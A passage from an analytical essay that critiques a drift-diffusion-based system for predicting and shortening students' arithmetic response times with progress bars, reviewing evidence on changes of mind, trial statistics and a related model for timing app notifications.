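Both columns cover the same person and questions. Xu and Zhang's students decided how long to take, so the right-hand column applies to them, where a slow answer is a reason for less confidence.

Experiments on perception give similar results. In *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence* (van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues, 2016), people judged the direction of moving dots and pushed a handle to one of four targets to show both their answer and whether their confidence was high or low. All four participants in the main analysis were faster and more accurate when they were more confident.

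*Diffusion limit of the 2PL model* (2026) connects the drift-diffusion model to a standard way of scoring educational tests, in which the chance of a right answer depends on the gap between a student's ability and the question's difficulty. In this model, answers are slowest when ability and difficulty match. Students equally far above and below the difficulty have the same distribution of response times, because reversing the drift only swaps the boundaries. A student who finds a question far too hard therefore gets it wrong as quickly as a student who finds it trivial answers it, so speed alone doesn't indicate accuracy.

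### Inside a single decision

A rise in average accuracy doesn't imply that any single path rises. With a drift of 0.5 and noise of 1, the accumulated evidence points to the wrong answer after one second in 31% of cases, and many of those paths later recover.

Smaller reversals are common. Xu and Zhang's frames last a fifth of a second. The evidence in this example moves forward by an average of 0.1 per frame, with a standard deviation of 0.45, so it moves backwards in 41% of frames. The chance that it moves forward for 20 frames in a row is about 1 in 40,000. Even at a drift of 2, the evidence moves backwards in 19% of frames.

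Accuracy limits how far Xu and Zhang could argue that arithmetic is less noisy than this, because it determines how strong the drift and boundary are relative to the noise. Among questions that people get right 88% of the time, about 24% of the right answers come from paths that were at some point at least halfway to the wrong boundary. If students get 96% right, the figure is still about 16%, so on this model even a student who rarely makes a mistake would regularly lean the wrong way before answering.

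The reply would be stronger if arithmetic didn't involve diffusion. Ratcliff and McKoon exclude reasoning tasks from the diffusion model's scope, so its prediction of frequent reversals may not apply to a student doing a subtraction. If it doesn't, we have to examine the student's path to an answer as a calculation.

### A calculation can move away from its answer

Suppose a student who never makes a mistake has to judge whether 71 ≡ 37 (mod 4), and she knows that a quarter of such statements are true. She starts out 75% confident that this one is false. She then notices that both numbers are odd, so their difference is even. Half of all even numbers are divisible by 4, so her confidence drops to 50%. Finally she works out that the difference is 34, which is not divisible by 4, and her confidence rises to 100%.

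Her belief in the right answer fell before it rose, even though the process had no noise. Having a single correct answer and a reliable method for finding it doesn't guarantee that belief will move steadily towards it. Xu and Zhang's first step therefore fails as an argument, even if arithmetic is less random than social choice.

The example also illustrates a general rule of probability, which is that an ideal reasoner can't expect further thought to raise or lower her belief on average. If she believes "yes" with 60% probability and expects to believe it with 70% after more thought, she already has grounds for 70%. Before our student checks whether the numbers are odd or even, she knows that the check will either raise her belief in "true" from 25% to 50% or lower it to zero, with equal probability, so the average of her possible beliefs after the check is still 25%.

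A person can still become more confident as she deliberates. In the drift-diffusion example with a drift of 0.5 in an unknown direction and a boundary of 1, she will finish 73% sure of one answer or the other. She can predict at the start that her confidence will rise from 50% to 73%, but not which answer she will favour. An observer who knows the right answer can also predict that her belief in it will rise, on average, from 50% to 61%. Xu and Zhang's curve shows the probability of one named answer rising from 0.5, so it can only be drawn by someone who knows how the deliberation ended.

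It's debatable how far the rule applies to calculation. A student gathers no outside evidence while she subtracts 37 from 71, and an ideal reasoner with unlimited computing power would know the answer at once, so its belief would not change during the calculation. The rule extends to an ordinary student if she treats the result of each unfinished step as an uncertain fact and has accurate expectations about it. Real students may not meet these conditions, but even if their expectations are inaccurate, there is no particular reason for their belief in the answer to rise smoothly.

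Pinheiro-Chagas, Dotan and colleagues (2017), in *Finger Tracking Reveals the Covert Stages of Mental Arithmetic*, come closest to recording the path of deliberation towards an answer. Thirty adults solved single-digit additions and subtractions by sliding a finger across a tablet to the answer on a line from 0 to 10. Each movement took about a second. The problem appeared only once the finger was moving, so the finger's path could reflect the calculation as it happened.

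The finger first headed for the larger number in the problem, whether that number came first or second, and then veered towards the answer. In 9 − 8, it set off towards 9, at the far end of the line from the correct answer. Its average course then matched the course for 9 − 0, then 9 − 1, then 9 − 2, and so on. Each extra unit subtracted delayed the divergence by about 60 milliseconds. The operation sign also briefly shifted the finger, to the right for a plus and to the left for a minus, between roughly 0.5 and 0.8 seconds.

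Pinheiro-Chagas and colleagues conclude that people start from the larger number and move along a mental number line in steps. If so, part of the process is steady, which supports Xu and Zhang, but the steady part comes after a movement away from the answer. The position of a finger on a number line also isn't evidence for "true" or "false". For example, a student may subtract steadily to get 34 and still not know whether 34 is divisible by 4.

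Brain recordings haven't yet shown the path that deliberation takes to an answer. In *Decoding the processing stages of mental arithmetic with magnetoencephalography*, Pinheiro-Chagas, Piazza and Dehaene (2019) recorded the magnetic fields produced by brain activity while people calculated and then judged a proposed result. The researchers could tell addition from subtraction during almost the whole trial after the sign appeared, but they could not decode the result that people had worked out in their heads.

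### Changes of mind

Some reversals are large enough to show in a person's movements. Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009), in *Changes of mind in decision-making*, asked three people to judge whether dots were moving left or right and to push a handle to the matching target. The dots vanished as soon as the handle moved. On most trials the hand went straight to a target, but on some it started towards one and swerved to the other, usually correcting an error.

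Resulaj and colleagues explain these changes of mind by the time it takes to see and move. Because of these delays, evidence good enough to change a decision can come too late to influence it at first. The last 300 to 400 milliseconds of the motion stimulus did not affect the first choice, but the brain went on processing them after the hand had started to move. In their model, evidence keeps accumulating for a limited time after it reaches the boundary for the first choice, and the person switches if it then gets far enough towards the other side.

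The random fluctuations in the dots support this. Early fluctuations tended to favour the first choice, but on trials with a change of mind, those just before people moved the handle tended to favour the other direction. If people had pushed the handle the wrong way by accident, those late fluctuations wouldn't have predicted the swerve.

Van den Berg and colleagues found that participants changed their answer, their confidence or both on 2.0% to 8.8% of trials, depending on the person. Changes of confidence alone were at least about twice as common as changes of answer alone. So confidence can rise or fall after the decision even when the answer stays the same, which a curve that stops at the boundary doesn't show.

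The rate at which people change their minds differs widely between tasks. *An initial 'snapshot' of sensory information biases the likelihood and speed* reports changes of mind on 24% of trials, which raised accuracy from 67% to 80%. In *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, patients using a mouse changed course on about 10% of trials, although they had no time pressure and the information was still on the screen. *A Multiple-Choice Task with Changes of Mind* used mouse tracking and found occasional changes of mind with both two and four options. These percentages count only reversals that begin after the hand has started to move, so they can't measure how often people waver. *Motor Effort Alters Changes of Mind in Sensorimotor Decision Making* shows that the effort needed to change course also affects how often people change their minds.

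Haste may explain some visible reversals. When Resulaj and colleagues told two of their participants to slow down, the first choices became more accurate and changes of mind rarer. Xu and Zhang did tell their students to put accuracy first. In the model, slowing down means a higher boundary, which leaves the wavering in place but moves it to before the hand starts, where no one can see it. *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence* (Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues, 2020) reports changes of mind that mostly followed slow first responses, which haste can't easily explain.

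These studies concern perception, and Resulaj and colleagues say their model would need additions to cover changes of mind that depend on memory or a new way of judging. Research on reasoning gives more support to the idea that deliberation moves steadily towards an answer. Bence Bago and Wim De Neys gave people logical problems with a tempting wrong answer. Participants first answered under a deadline while holding something else in memory, then reconsidered for as long as they liked. Most of those who ended with the right answer had given it at the start.

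So large reversals may be uncommon in reasoning. But two answers per problem can't show whether someone doubted a correct first answer, worked through the alternative and then returned to the first. The result also fits poorly with the idea that answers emerge gradually, since most of these people had the right answer before they had much time to think.

### Why averages look steadier than decisions

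Much of the evidence for gradual accumulation comes from averages, and averaging can produce a smooth rise that no single decision contains.

Sorting decisions by their final answer can make the average path appear to move towards that answer even when the evidence favours neither. If the drift is zero, the person is guessing, and the average path over all trials is flat. But if we average only the trials that ended in "yes", the path rises, because we have removed every trial that ended in "no". With the boundary and noise at 1, the selected paths initially climb at an average rate of 1 per second. A real drift of that size would produce 88% correct answers, but here the stimulus contains no information.

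Researchers routinely sort trials by the choice made, and for good reasons. *Neural integrators for decision making* (2011), for example, groups 400 simulated trials with no net motion by the direction chosen, to find out which fluctuations preceded each choice. It would be a mistake, though, to treat the average of each group as a typical decision. Xu and Zhang's system in effect sorts trials in advance, since its curve always runs towards the classifier's answer.

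Averaging can also make sudden jumps look like a gradual rise. If a student knows nothing about a question until a sudden insight, and the insight is equally likely at any moment over four seconds, her average knowledge across many questions rises in a straight line during that time.

Neuroscientists have argued for years over whether one of their best-known findings shows gradual accumulation or an average of sudden jumps. When monkeys judge the direction of moving dots, the average firing of neurons in the lateral intraparietal area, a region involved in eye movements, rises gradually before the answer, and rises more steeply when the motion is stronger. *Large-scale high-density brain-wide neural recording in nonhuman primates* explains that researchers inferred accumulation from activity averaged over many decisions, because it was hard to record enough similar neurons at once to follow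 a single decision. Each neuron might have jumped from low to high activity at a different time on each trial, which would also make the average rise gradually.

Statistical attempts to tell ramps from steps have had mixed results. *Slowly evolving dopaminergic activity modulates the moment-to-moment probability of reward-related self-timed movements* compared the two using dopamine signals from animals that timed their own movements for a reward. A ramp fitted about half the single trials better and a step fitted the rest better, although further analyses favoured ramps. Both descriptions could be right at different scales, since *Cortical circuit-based lossless neural integrator for perceptual decision-making* notes that a population's activity can ramp while its individual neurons step.

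Recording many neurons at once now lets researchers compare single decisions. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that the lateral intraparietal area and the superior colliculus, which receives signals from it, have similar average activity but follow different dynamics on single trials. In *Dynamics of Neural Population Responses in Prefrontal Cortex Indicate Changes of Mind*, Kiani, Cueva and colleagues (2014) found signs of reversals within single trials.

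Neither side of this dispute offers much support for a steady path, since a single upward step never goes back but isn't gradual, and a noisy ramp is gradual but sometimes goes back. The difference matters for the progress bar, because a student who is waiting for an insight has no partly accumulated evidence for the bar to increase. The bar could only make the insight come sooner or lead her to guess.

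### Falling boundaries and the spread of response times

A person can also reach an answer while her evidence stays level, if the boundary falls to that level. For example, her evidence might stay at 0.5 from one second onward. She does not answer while the boundary is at 1, but if it has fallen to 0.5 by two seconds, she answers.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect a falling boundary, since a long wait suggests a hard question and more thinking may not be worth the time. The evidence is mixed. Deadlines and instructions to hurry seem to encourage a falling boundary, but in some comparisons a falling boundary fits the data no better than a fixed one. The rate of fall is also hard to estimate, because a change in the assumed non-decision time can look like a change in that rate. Xu and Zhang's progress bar might make a boundary fall.

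Response times and answers together can help to settle the matter. If all the questions have the same drift, the share of right answers at each decision time, p(t), determines the height of the boundary b(t) at that time:

$$b(t)=\frac{s^2}{2v}\ln\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)}$$

With the drift and noise both set to 1, the boundary would have fallen from 1 to 0.5 if 88% of choices made at half a second were correct but only 73% of those made at two seconds were. Fudenberg, Newey and colleagues built a statistical test on this relation between accuracy and the boundary in *Testing the Drift-Diffusion Model* (2020). They estimate the drift and boundary from the data without assuming a shape for the boundary, then check whether a diffusion process with those values would produce the observed response times. Xu and Zhang cite the paper only for its definition of the model.

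Mixing questions of different difficulty would make the test unreliable. In the earlier table, accuracy falls from 90% to 75% although the boundary never moves, and an analyst who assumed the same drift for every question would wrongly conclude that the boundary falls. Running the test on arithmetic would require groups of questions that are equally hard for the same student, but Xu and Zhang generated their questions at random.

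The spread of response times is also informative. In *Distributional signatures of computation*, Van Valkenhoef, Schuman and colleagues (2026) studied how people search an image. They recruited 94 people, some through the Mental Calculation World Cup, though the task involved no calculation. Participants looked for a small face made of 49 black and white pixels, hidden among up to about 320,000 others.

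The researchers compared the results with three models. One samples places at random and updates a map of where the face might be. Another uses that map to choose where to look next. The third, a simple network of spiking neurons, looks at random places and pauses to confirm anything promising, but has no memory of where it has already looked. In all three, as in people, the mean search time rose roughly in proportion to the size of the image, so the researchers had to compare the distributions of search times to tell the models apart. The network without a map came closest to the human data, and the model that sampled at random while keeping a map was furthest from them.

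The same method can be applied to arithmetic, though this result can't be carried over directly. Suppose a student solves a problem in four independent stages of equal average length, each with a standard deviation of half its mean. Her total time then has a standard deviation of a quarter of its mean. For a diffusion process with drift, boundary and noise all set to 1, the standard deviation is about three-quarters of the mean. If one student's times on similar questions had a narrow, fairly symmetrical spread, that would suggest a sequence of steps, while a wide spread with a long tail would suggest diffusion. Van Valkenhoef and colleagues caution that different mechanisms can produce similar distributions and that one person may use several, so the comparison could more easily count against an explanation than prove one.

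Xu and Zhang's noiseless path predicts no such spread at all, so it fails this test however the data turn out.

### When a smooth path is good enough

A better defence of the monotone path than Xu and Zhang's is that, once the answer and the response time are known, the average of all the paths that would have led there does rise. In a similar shortcut from neuroscience, *Direct observation of the neural computations underlying a single decision* fits a straight ramp to each decision to approximate the expected signal, given the choice and the response time. This fit assumes only that the averages of the underlying process look roughly like ramps, not that the process is a diffusion.

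The average path of a diffusion process can be calculated exactly. In one of the system's outputs, an answer has a probability of 0.95 and a mean time of 4 seconds, which implies a boundary of about 2.56 when the noise is 1. Among decisions that reach that boundary after exactly 4 seconds, the average path is 10% of the way there after one second, 22% after two and 41% after three, so it covers more than half the distance in the last second. Once the boundary reached and the decision time are known, the drift doesn't affect these figures.

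The average path rises late because evidence that came close to the boundary earlier would probably have crossed it and ended the decision sooner. So the path is monotone, as the defence requires, but it looks quite unlike a straight line or a symmetrical S-curve, both of which are halfway up after two seconds.

The shape of the path changes how much time the simulation agent's push is predicted to save. In the earlier worked example, a steady push moved the answer from frame 20 to frame 17 on a straight path, and to frame 14 on a logistic curve cut off at 0.95. On this late-rising average, the same push has brought the evidence only 91% of the way by frame 19, so the answer still comes at frame 20. The predicted saving is therefore 0.6 seconds, 1.2 seconds or nothing, depending on a curve that nobody has measured. Training can partly compensate, because the agent can learn to push harder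 or less hard, but that makes the size of its pushes a poor measure of how strongly the bar affects a student.

A smooth average also causes problems when researchers use it to estimate what happens inside a decision. In *Time-Averaged Drift Approximations are Inconsistent for Inference in Drift Diffusion Models*, Liu, Fengler and colleagues (2025) examined the common shortcut of replacing a changing drift with its average up to the moment of the answer. The drift may change during a decision because, for instance, a shopper looks at one product and then another.

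Their simplest case has one boundary at 1 and a drift that stops after half a second. From 10,000 simulated response times, the correct method estimated a true drift of 1 as 0.996, while the shortcut estimated it as 2.6. The shortcut's estimate is too high because it attributes the whole distance to drift, even though noise carries many of the slower paths to the boundary after the drift has stopped. The drift would have to be 2 to cover a distance of 1 in half a second, so with enough data the shortcut's estimate is always above 2, even if the true drift is zero.

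More data doesn't remove the error, and its size depends on other features of the people and the task. Liu and colleagues simulated two groups that differed both in how much attention affected their choices and in the range of values they gave the options. In 69 of 200 repetitions, a test based on the shortcut identified the wrong group as having the weaker effect, while the correct method never did. The drift probably changes during arithmetic too, since subtracting and then checking divisibility are different activities.

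None of this need matter for forecasting response times. If the regressor's predicted time is about right and the progress bar shifts it by a modest amount, a smooth curve is a convenient way to spread the correction over the frames, and it only needs to be accurate on new students and questions. A straight line might work just as well, which would be easy to check.

The curve can't show what a student is thinking partway through a question. If it rises in a straight line to 0.95 over four seconds, the system would put every student at about 0.73 after two seconds, clearly leaning towards the predicted answer. In the diffusion model with the same answer probability and mean time, about one student in five would be leaning towards the other answer at that moment.

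## Using predictions to change when a person answers

A designer who only wants students to answer faster needs to predict whether showing the progress bar will speed up the next answer. She may not need to know what the student is thinking, and the smooth curve in Xu and Zhang's system reveals little about that. A program that uses such a prediction to decide whether to show or hide the bar is a controller.

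A controller depends on the difference between two forecasts, one with the bar and one without. Suppose a student would take 4.5 seconds without the bar and 4.2 with it. One predictor gives 5.5 and 5.2 seconds. Both forecasts are more than 20% too high, but a controller using them would correctly show the bar. Another predictor gives 4.6 and 4.7 seconds. These forecasts are off by only 2% and 12%, but a controller using them would wrongly hide the bar. Mean absolute percentage error is therefore a poor guide to how useful a predictor is for control.

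### Practising on simulated students

In *Cognitive Exoskeleton*, Xu and Zhang trained a second reinforcement-learning model, the regulation agent, to decide when to show the bar. They trained it on the simulation agent instead of real students. Training took about 50,000 questions, which would have taken students almost 70 hours at five seconds each, and every change to the regulation agent's settings would have meant another study. The regulation agent also starts out acting more or less at random, which could have made the first students perform worse.

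Before each question, the regulation agent receives the student's average response time so far and their ten most recent response times. It outputs 1 to show the bar or 0 to hide it. It has no information about the question or whether the student's answers were right.

It gets one reward after each question and another at the end of the session:

$$r_{\text{step}} = R_{\text{init}} - R_i, \qquad r_{\text{end}} = \frac{\Delta - 0.1054}{0.1054}$$

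R_init is the typical response time without a bar in the first study, and R_i is the response time on question i. Δ is the overall reduction in average response time, as a share of R_init. The target of 10.54% is the reduction in the first study's random group, which sped up the most.

The target turns out to have almost no influence on what the agent learns. Over N questions, and ignoring any discount on later rewards, the total is

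$$N R_{\text{init}}\,\Delta + \frac{\Delta}{0.1054} - 1$$

With 300 questions and an initial time of 5 seconds, the first term is 1,500Δ and the second is about 9.5Δ. The total rises steadily with Δ both below and above the 10.54% target, so a target of 5% or 20% would favour the same behaviour. In the formula, R_init adds the same amount to the step rewards whatever the agent does, which explains why Xu and Zhang found that its value made little difference.

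Neither reward depends on accuracy or anxiety. Even if one did, the agent couldn't have learned to avoid careless answers from the simulated students, because the classifier determines their answers and the bar changes only their response times.

The simulated students also don't remember earlier bars, so they can't get used to the bar or tired of it. Their response time depends on the question, its number in the session and the bar currently on the screen. The regulation agent can learn almost nothing about the next question from past response times, because the next question is random. If the bar speeds up these students on average, the best policy in the simulation should therefore be to show it almost every time. An agent trained this way has little opportunity to learn when a real person needs a bar.

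### The trial with real students

Xu and Zhang recruited 80 students, with an average age of 20, and assigned them at random to two groups of 40. They lost one student's data to a technical problem and analysed the other 79.

Each student answered 100 questions in a control session without bars and 100 in a feedback session with them. In one group the regulation agent controlled when the bar appeared, and in the other it had a 50% chance of appearing on each question. Half of each group did the control session first, so that the effects of practice and tiredness would largely cancel out. Pay depended on accuracy first and speed second. It ranged from $20 to $70, minus $1 for each wrong answer, with a minimum of $10.

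On average, students in the agent group were 0.297 seconds faster in the feedback session than in the control session, and students in the random group were 0.094 seconds faster. The reductions averaged 5.3% and 1.1% of each student's time in the control session. The table gives the p-values for the difference between the groups and for whether that difference depended on which session came first (the interaction). "Absolute" changes are in the original units, and "relative" changes are shares of the control session's value.

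| Measure | Group difference, absolute | Group difference, relative | Interaction, absolute | Interaction, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Accuracy | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.87 |
| Attention | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Anxiety | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.37 seconds for the difference in response time between the groups. This is good evidence that the agent's bars had more effect than random ones, but the advantage could be large or almost negligible. The agent group's 0.297 seconds adds up to about half a minute over a hundred questions. Xu and Zhang removed answers that took longer than 10 seconds, so the averages leave out the longest delays.

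As in the first study, finding no difference in accuracy doesn't rule out a small drop. In the drift-diffusion model, lowering the boundary enough to shorten decision time by 5.3% would reduce accuracy from 96% to about 95.5%. That is one extra mistake in 200 questions, which a trial of this size would probably not detect.

Students rated their attention and anxiety from 1 to 7 after each session. Attention was lower after the second session regardless of which session came second, which is consistent with fatigue. The change in anxiety did not differ significantly between the groups, but the difference between the groups in relative anxiety depended on session order (p = 0.016).

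The direction of this interaction is unclear because Xu and Zhang don't give the four averages behind it. The interaction was significant only for relative changes, which are a strange way to treat a seven-point scale because going from 1 to 2 counts as a 100% increase in anxiety, while going from 6 to 7 counts as 17%. Xu and Zhang also ran 24 tests on the four measures, and about one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance even if nothing had an effect. They point out that most anxiety scores were lower in the agent group, but the trial doesn't establish that the agent causes less anxiety than random bars.

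The interviews give some reason to keep measuring anxiety. Students knew there was no penalty when the bar filled up, but they still tried to answer before it did, which made them feel more stressed. One student in the random group said the bar stopped him from concentrating, while one in the agent group felt anxious at first but got used to it.

### Why a rough forecast can be enough

The simulation agent's average error was about 30%, or 1.5 seconds for a five-second answer. This is five times the effect the regulation agent had on real students, so it may seem odd that a program trained on such poor forecasts could have any useful effect.

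The regulation agent learns from averages over many questions, and averaging shrinks random errors. Suppose the errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If we compare 50 simulated questions with the bar and 50 without it, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.3 seconds, as large as the bar's effect. With 25,000 of each, the standard error is 0.013 seconds.

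Errors that affect both forecasts equally don't matter either, as the first predictor in the example above showed. Systematic errors in the predicted effect of the bar are the dangerous ones. If simulated students speed up by 0.3 seconds when they see the bar and real students slow down by 0.1, more practice will make the agent more certain to show the bar at the wrong times.

The simulation's accuracy on this effect depends on the data used to build it. Only the first study's random group, which had seven students, allows a clean comparison of the same person's answers with and without the bar. In the rule group, the bar appeared after slow, inaccurate answers, so a model could wrongly attribute a student's temporary poor performance to the bar. Xu and Zhang used the general simulation model, which pools all four groups.

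Control that works on average can also fail for some people. If the changes in response time in the agent group follow a bell curve, about nine of the 40 students were no faster in the feedback session. Xu and Zhang acknowledge that a few students did not improve and suggest adapting the agent to each user. This would take a lot of data. If a student's response times have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, an effect of 0.3 seconds reaches twice its standard error only after about 350 questions with the bar and 350 without it. Answering that many arithmetic questions takes an hour, and the student may change during that time.

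### Random bars in the two studies

Random bars appeared to reduce response times by 10.5% in the first study but by only 1.1% in the second. The second result is compatible with no effect, since its 95% interval runs from a reduction of about 4% to an increase of about 2%.

The two percentages are relative to different baselines, though. In the first study, the baseline was the start of the same session, when students were already seeing bars. In the second, it was a whole session without bars.

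The same behaviour can produce both results. For example, a student might take 5 seconds to answer without a bar. Random bars distract her at first, so she averages 5.3 seconds in the first fifth of the session, then 4.75 seconds in the rest as she gets used to them. Her response time falls by 10.4% by the first study's measure, from 5.3 to 4.75 seconds, but by only 2.8% by the second study's measure, from 5 seconds without bars to an average of 4.86 seconds with them.

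Practice also contributes to the first measure but mostly cancels out of the second. Most of the random group's reduction remains after subtracting the change in the group that never saw a bar, but both groups were small. Sessions in the first study were also three times as long, which gave students more time to get used to the bar.

Xu and Zhang's second trial includes a measure closer to the first study's. They divided the feedback session into five blocks of 20 questions and compared response times in each later block with those in the first. Response times in the random group fell at first but later rose, while those in the agent group kept falling. Random bars didn't produce a lasting speed-up on this measure either, although the session may have been too short for one to appear.

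Xu and Zhang chose random bars as the baseline because these bars had worked best in the first study. But random bars had so little effect in the second study that the agent's better performance is a weaker result than it would otherwise have been. Showing the bar every time might have worked as well as the agent.

### What a matched control would show

The agent also changed how many bars students saw. In the random group, about half the questions in every block had a bar. In the agent group, the share was above half in the first block, dropped in the second and then rose slowly until the end. The agent's advantage could therefore come from the number of bars, from when they appeared in the session, or from how the agent responded to each student.

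Xu and Zhang favour the last explanation. They suggest that the agent showed fewer bars when bars were slowing a student down, and that it had probably learned from the simulation that the bar causes more anxiety later in a session. But the simulated students have no anxiety, and earlier bars don't affect how they react to a new one. The early drop might have a more ordinary cause, such as the incomplete list of ten recent response times during the first half of the first block.

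A matched control group would settle this. Each student in the agent group would have a partner in the control group who sees bars on the same question numbers. If the agent showed a student the bar on questions 3, 4 and 9, the partner would see it on those questions too. Both groups would get the same number of bars at the same points in the session, but the bars would depend on the student's own speed only in the agent group.

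If the agent group was still faster, the benefit would come from adapting to each student. If the two groups did equally well, nobody would need a regulation agent once they had found a good fixed schedule. A third group could see the same total number of bars in random positions, to separate the effect of the number from the effect of the positions.

Such a trial would have to be larger than Xu and Zhang's. It would need about 50 students per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the whole 0.2-second advantage, or about 200 per group if adapting to the student accounts for only half of that advantage.

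### From simulated to real users

Xu and Zhang first tested the trained agent on simulated students, and it cut their response times by the target of 10.5%. With real students, the reduction was 5.3%, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 7.5%. The upper end of that interval is about three-quarters of the target.

Part of the gap may come from how the simulation measures success. Simulated students get faster as the session goes on because the regressor learned this pattern from real students, and the reward counts all of that improvement as the agent's effect. The trial with real students mostly removed the effect of practice by varying the order of the sessions. Running the simulation with the bar always off would show how much of the simulated reduction came from practice.

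Simulated users can also be too easy to work with. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real people with 31 language models simulating users on a benchmark for AI agents that carry out tasks for people. The agents succeeded more often with simulated users, who also gave uniformly positive feedback where real users expressed dissatisfaction. These simulators hold conversations rather than produce response times, so the size of the gap doesn't carry over to Xu and Zhang's system, but a controller trained on unusually cooperative users will likewise seem better than it is.

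Xu and Zhang suggest that the trained agent might work on other tasks without retraining, since it uses only response times. But it receives those times in seconds, so a task with one-second or 30-second answers would give it times far outside the range it was trained on. Dividing each time by the student's own average would help, but the bar might still affect people differently in another task.

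### Calculating the best moment for a signal

*Approximating Drift-Diffusion Models for User Decisions Under Nudging and External Information* (Grivol, Halaburda and Tuzhilin, 2026) mathematically models when someone will act, such as by opening an app, and calculates when to send a notification to make the action more likely.

Grivol and colleagues' model has one boundary instead of two because it predicts only when the person will act. Models of traffic use the same form for actions such as braking. The evidence represents the person's willingness to act. It starts at zero, and when it reaches the boundary a, the person acts and the evidence returns to zero. The drift v(t) changes over time, so a notification can raise it for a while. Bontje and colleagues point out that in one-boundary models, a higher starting point has the same effect as a lower boundary. Since the evidence in Grivol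 and colleagues' model always starts at zero, someone already half inclined to open the app will appear to have a low boundary.

A changing drift makes the distribution of action times hard to calculate. One solution is to divide time into short stages with a constant drift in each. *A martingale analysis of first passage times of time-dependent Wiener diffusion models* (2015) demonstrates this with 20 stages, over which the drift rises from −0.2 to 0.3. The method works for numerical predictions but is awkward for deriving general results about when to send a signal.

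Grivol and colleagues instead give a single approximate formula. Let V(t) be the total drift accumulated since the last action, and set the noise to 1. After rearrangement, the probability density of an action at time t is approximately

$$p(t) \approx \frac{a - V(t) + t\,v(t)}{t^{3/2}}\;\phi\!\left(\frac{a - V(t)}{\sqrt{t}}\right)$$

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve.

The approximation comes from subtracting the accumulated drift from both the evidence and the boundary. This leaves pure noise that has to reach a moving boundary at height a − V(t). If the drift is constant, this boundary is a straight line, for which an exact formula exists. If the drift changes, the boundary is curved, and the approximation replaces it at each time t with its tangent line at t. The numerator, a − V(t) + t v(t), is the height of that line at time zero.

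Grivol and colleagues prove that the approximation holds as the boundary becomes very high, provided that the drift stays within fixed limits and can be integrated. In the simple example that Liu and colleagues used to test averaged drifts, the drift is 1 for half a second and then 0. The evidence is certain to reach the boundary eventually, so the probabilities over all times should add up to 1. The approximate formula gives a total of only 0.89 with the boundary at 1, 0.994 with the boundary at 2, and almost exactly 1 with the boundary at 5.

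The formula is still better than the shortcut that Liu and colleagues criticise, which replaces the drift with its average up to time t. The shortcut has only a in its numerator, so it does not account for whether the drift is above or below its average at the moment of action. In the same example, with the boundary at 1, the shortcut's probabilities add up to 1.41.

### When to send the signal

Suppose an app's developer wants as many people as possible to open the app at least once before a deadline, such as the end of the day. Grivol and colleagues derive two results about when to send notifications, both for high boundaries.

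If a notification never lowers the drift, it is best to send it immediately. This is true even without the approximation, as long as the effect depends only on the time since the notification. For any pattern of noise, sending the notification earlier leaves the evidence at least as high at every later moment, so the person acts at least as soon.

The second result covers notifications that help for a time r and then do harm, perhaps because they become annoying. The later the developer sends such a notification, the more likely the person is to act before the deadline, at least until time r before the deadline.

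Suppose a notification raises the drift by 0.4 per hour for two hours, then lowers it by 0.1 per hour after that. The deadline is 12 hours away. If the developer sends the notification now, its total contribution by the deadline is 0.8 − 1.0 = −0.2, which is worse than sending nothing. If she waits eight hours, the contribution is 0.6, and if she waits ten, it is 0.8. If she waits 11, it is only 0.4, because only one hour remains.

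The total at the deadline matters so much because the boundary is high. Few people reach it in time, and most who do get there near the end. With a low boundary, the advice can be wrong. Suppose the notification gives a short, strong push larger than the boundary. Sending it immediately would make nearly everyone act. If the developer waits, some people's willingness will have fallen too far for the same push to be enough.

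Using the result therefore requires a good estimate of how a notification's effect changes over time. Ordinary app records may not provide one, because apps often send notifications to people who have been inactive. Those people would look less responsive than they are, like the students in the first study who saw a bar only after slow answers.

The answer also depends on the developer's goal. The calculation measures only whether someone opens the app before the deadline, and includes no penalty for interrupting them and no value for what they do afterwards. The regulation agent's reward is similarly narrow, since it depends only on time.

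### The test on watch times

Grivol and colleagues tested the model on about 12.3 million records of how long people watched short videos, from the KuaiRec 2.0 dataset. Here the action is to stop watching.

Many people skip a video almost at once, and Grivol and colleagues argue that such cases involve virtually no decision process. These quick skips also poorly suit an approximation that needs high boundaries. The researchers therefore combined their model with EGMN, an existing watch-time predictor. EGMN first predicts whether a view will be longer than about two-thirds of all views. If so, the diffusion model predicts the watch time; otherwise, EGMN's prediction is used. In the diffusion model, a neural network sets the boundary from information about the user and the video, and the drift changes with the time spent watching.

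The table compares the combined model with the best of four existing methods on each measure. XAUC is the share of pairs of views that a method orders correctly by watch time, so guessing would score 0.5. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the predicted distribution is from the real one, with zero meaning a perfect match.

| Measure | Best existing method | Combined model |
|---|---|---|
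| Mean absolute error | 4.39 | 4.28 |
| XAUC | 0.588 | 0.605 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 0.857 | 0.206 |

The average error in predicting individual watch times fell by only 2.3%. Grivol and colleagues report a 16.1% improvement in XAUC, but the score rose by only 2.9%. The larger figure matches the gain of 0.017 divided by 0.105, the combined model's lead over guessing. The predicted distribution of watch times, where a diffusion model should help most, improved far more, with the divergence falling by 76%.

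Some of the improvement may come from treating short and long views separately. Keeping EGMN for the short views but replacing the changing drift with a constant one would show how much the changing drift contributes.

The watch-time test supports the model's predictions but not its advice on notifications, because the drift in the test depended on viewing time and not on any signal. The advice is based on mathematics, and the abstract of *Approximating Drift-Diffusion Models for User Decisions under Nudging and External Information* limits the timing results to the "approximation framework". The abstract also mentions an evaluation in simulated environments, which can check the formula against simulated paths but can't show how real people react to a notification.

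*Multi-Granularity Distribution Modeling for Video Watch Time Prediction via Exponential-Gaussian Mixture Network* (2025) reports tests of EGMN on recorded data and in randomised comparisons among live users of the Xiaohongshu app. The live comparisons tested EGMN as part of a video recommender, so they don't test the diffusion model or its timing rule.

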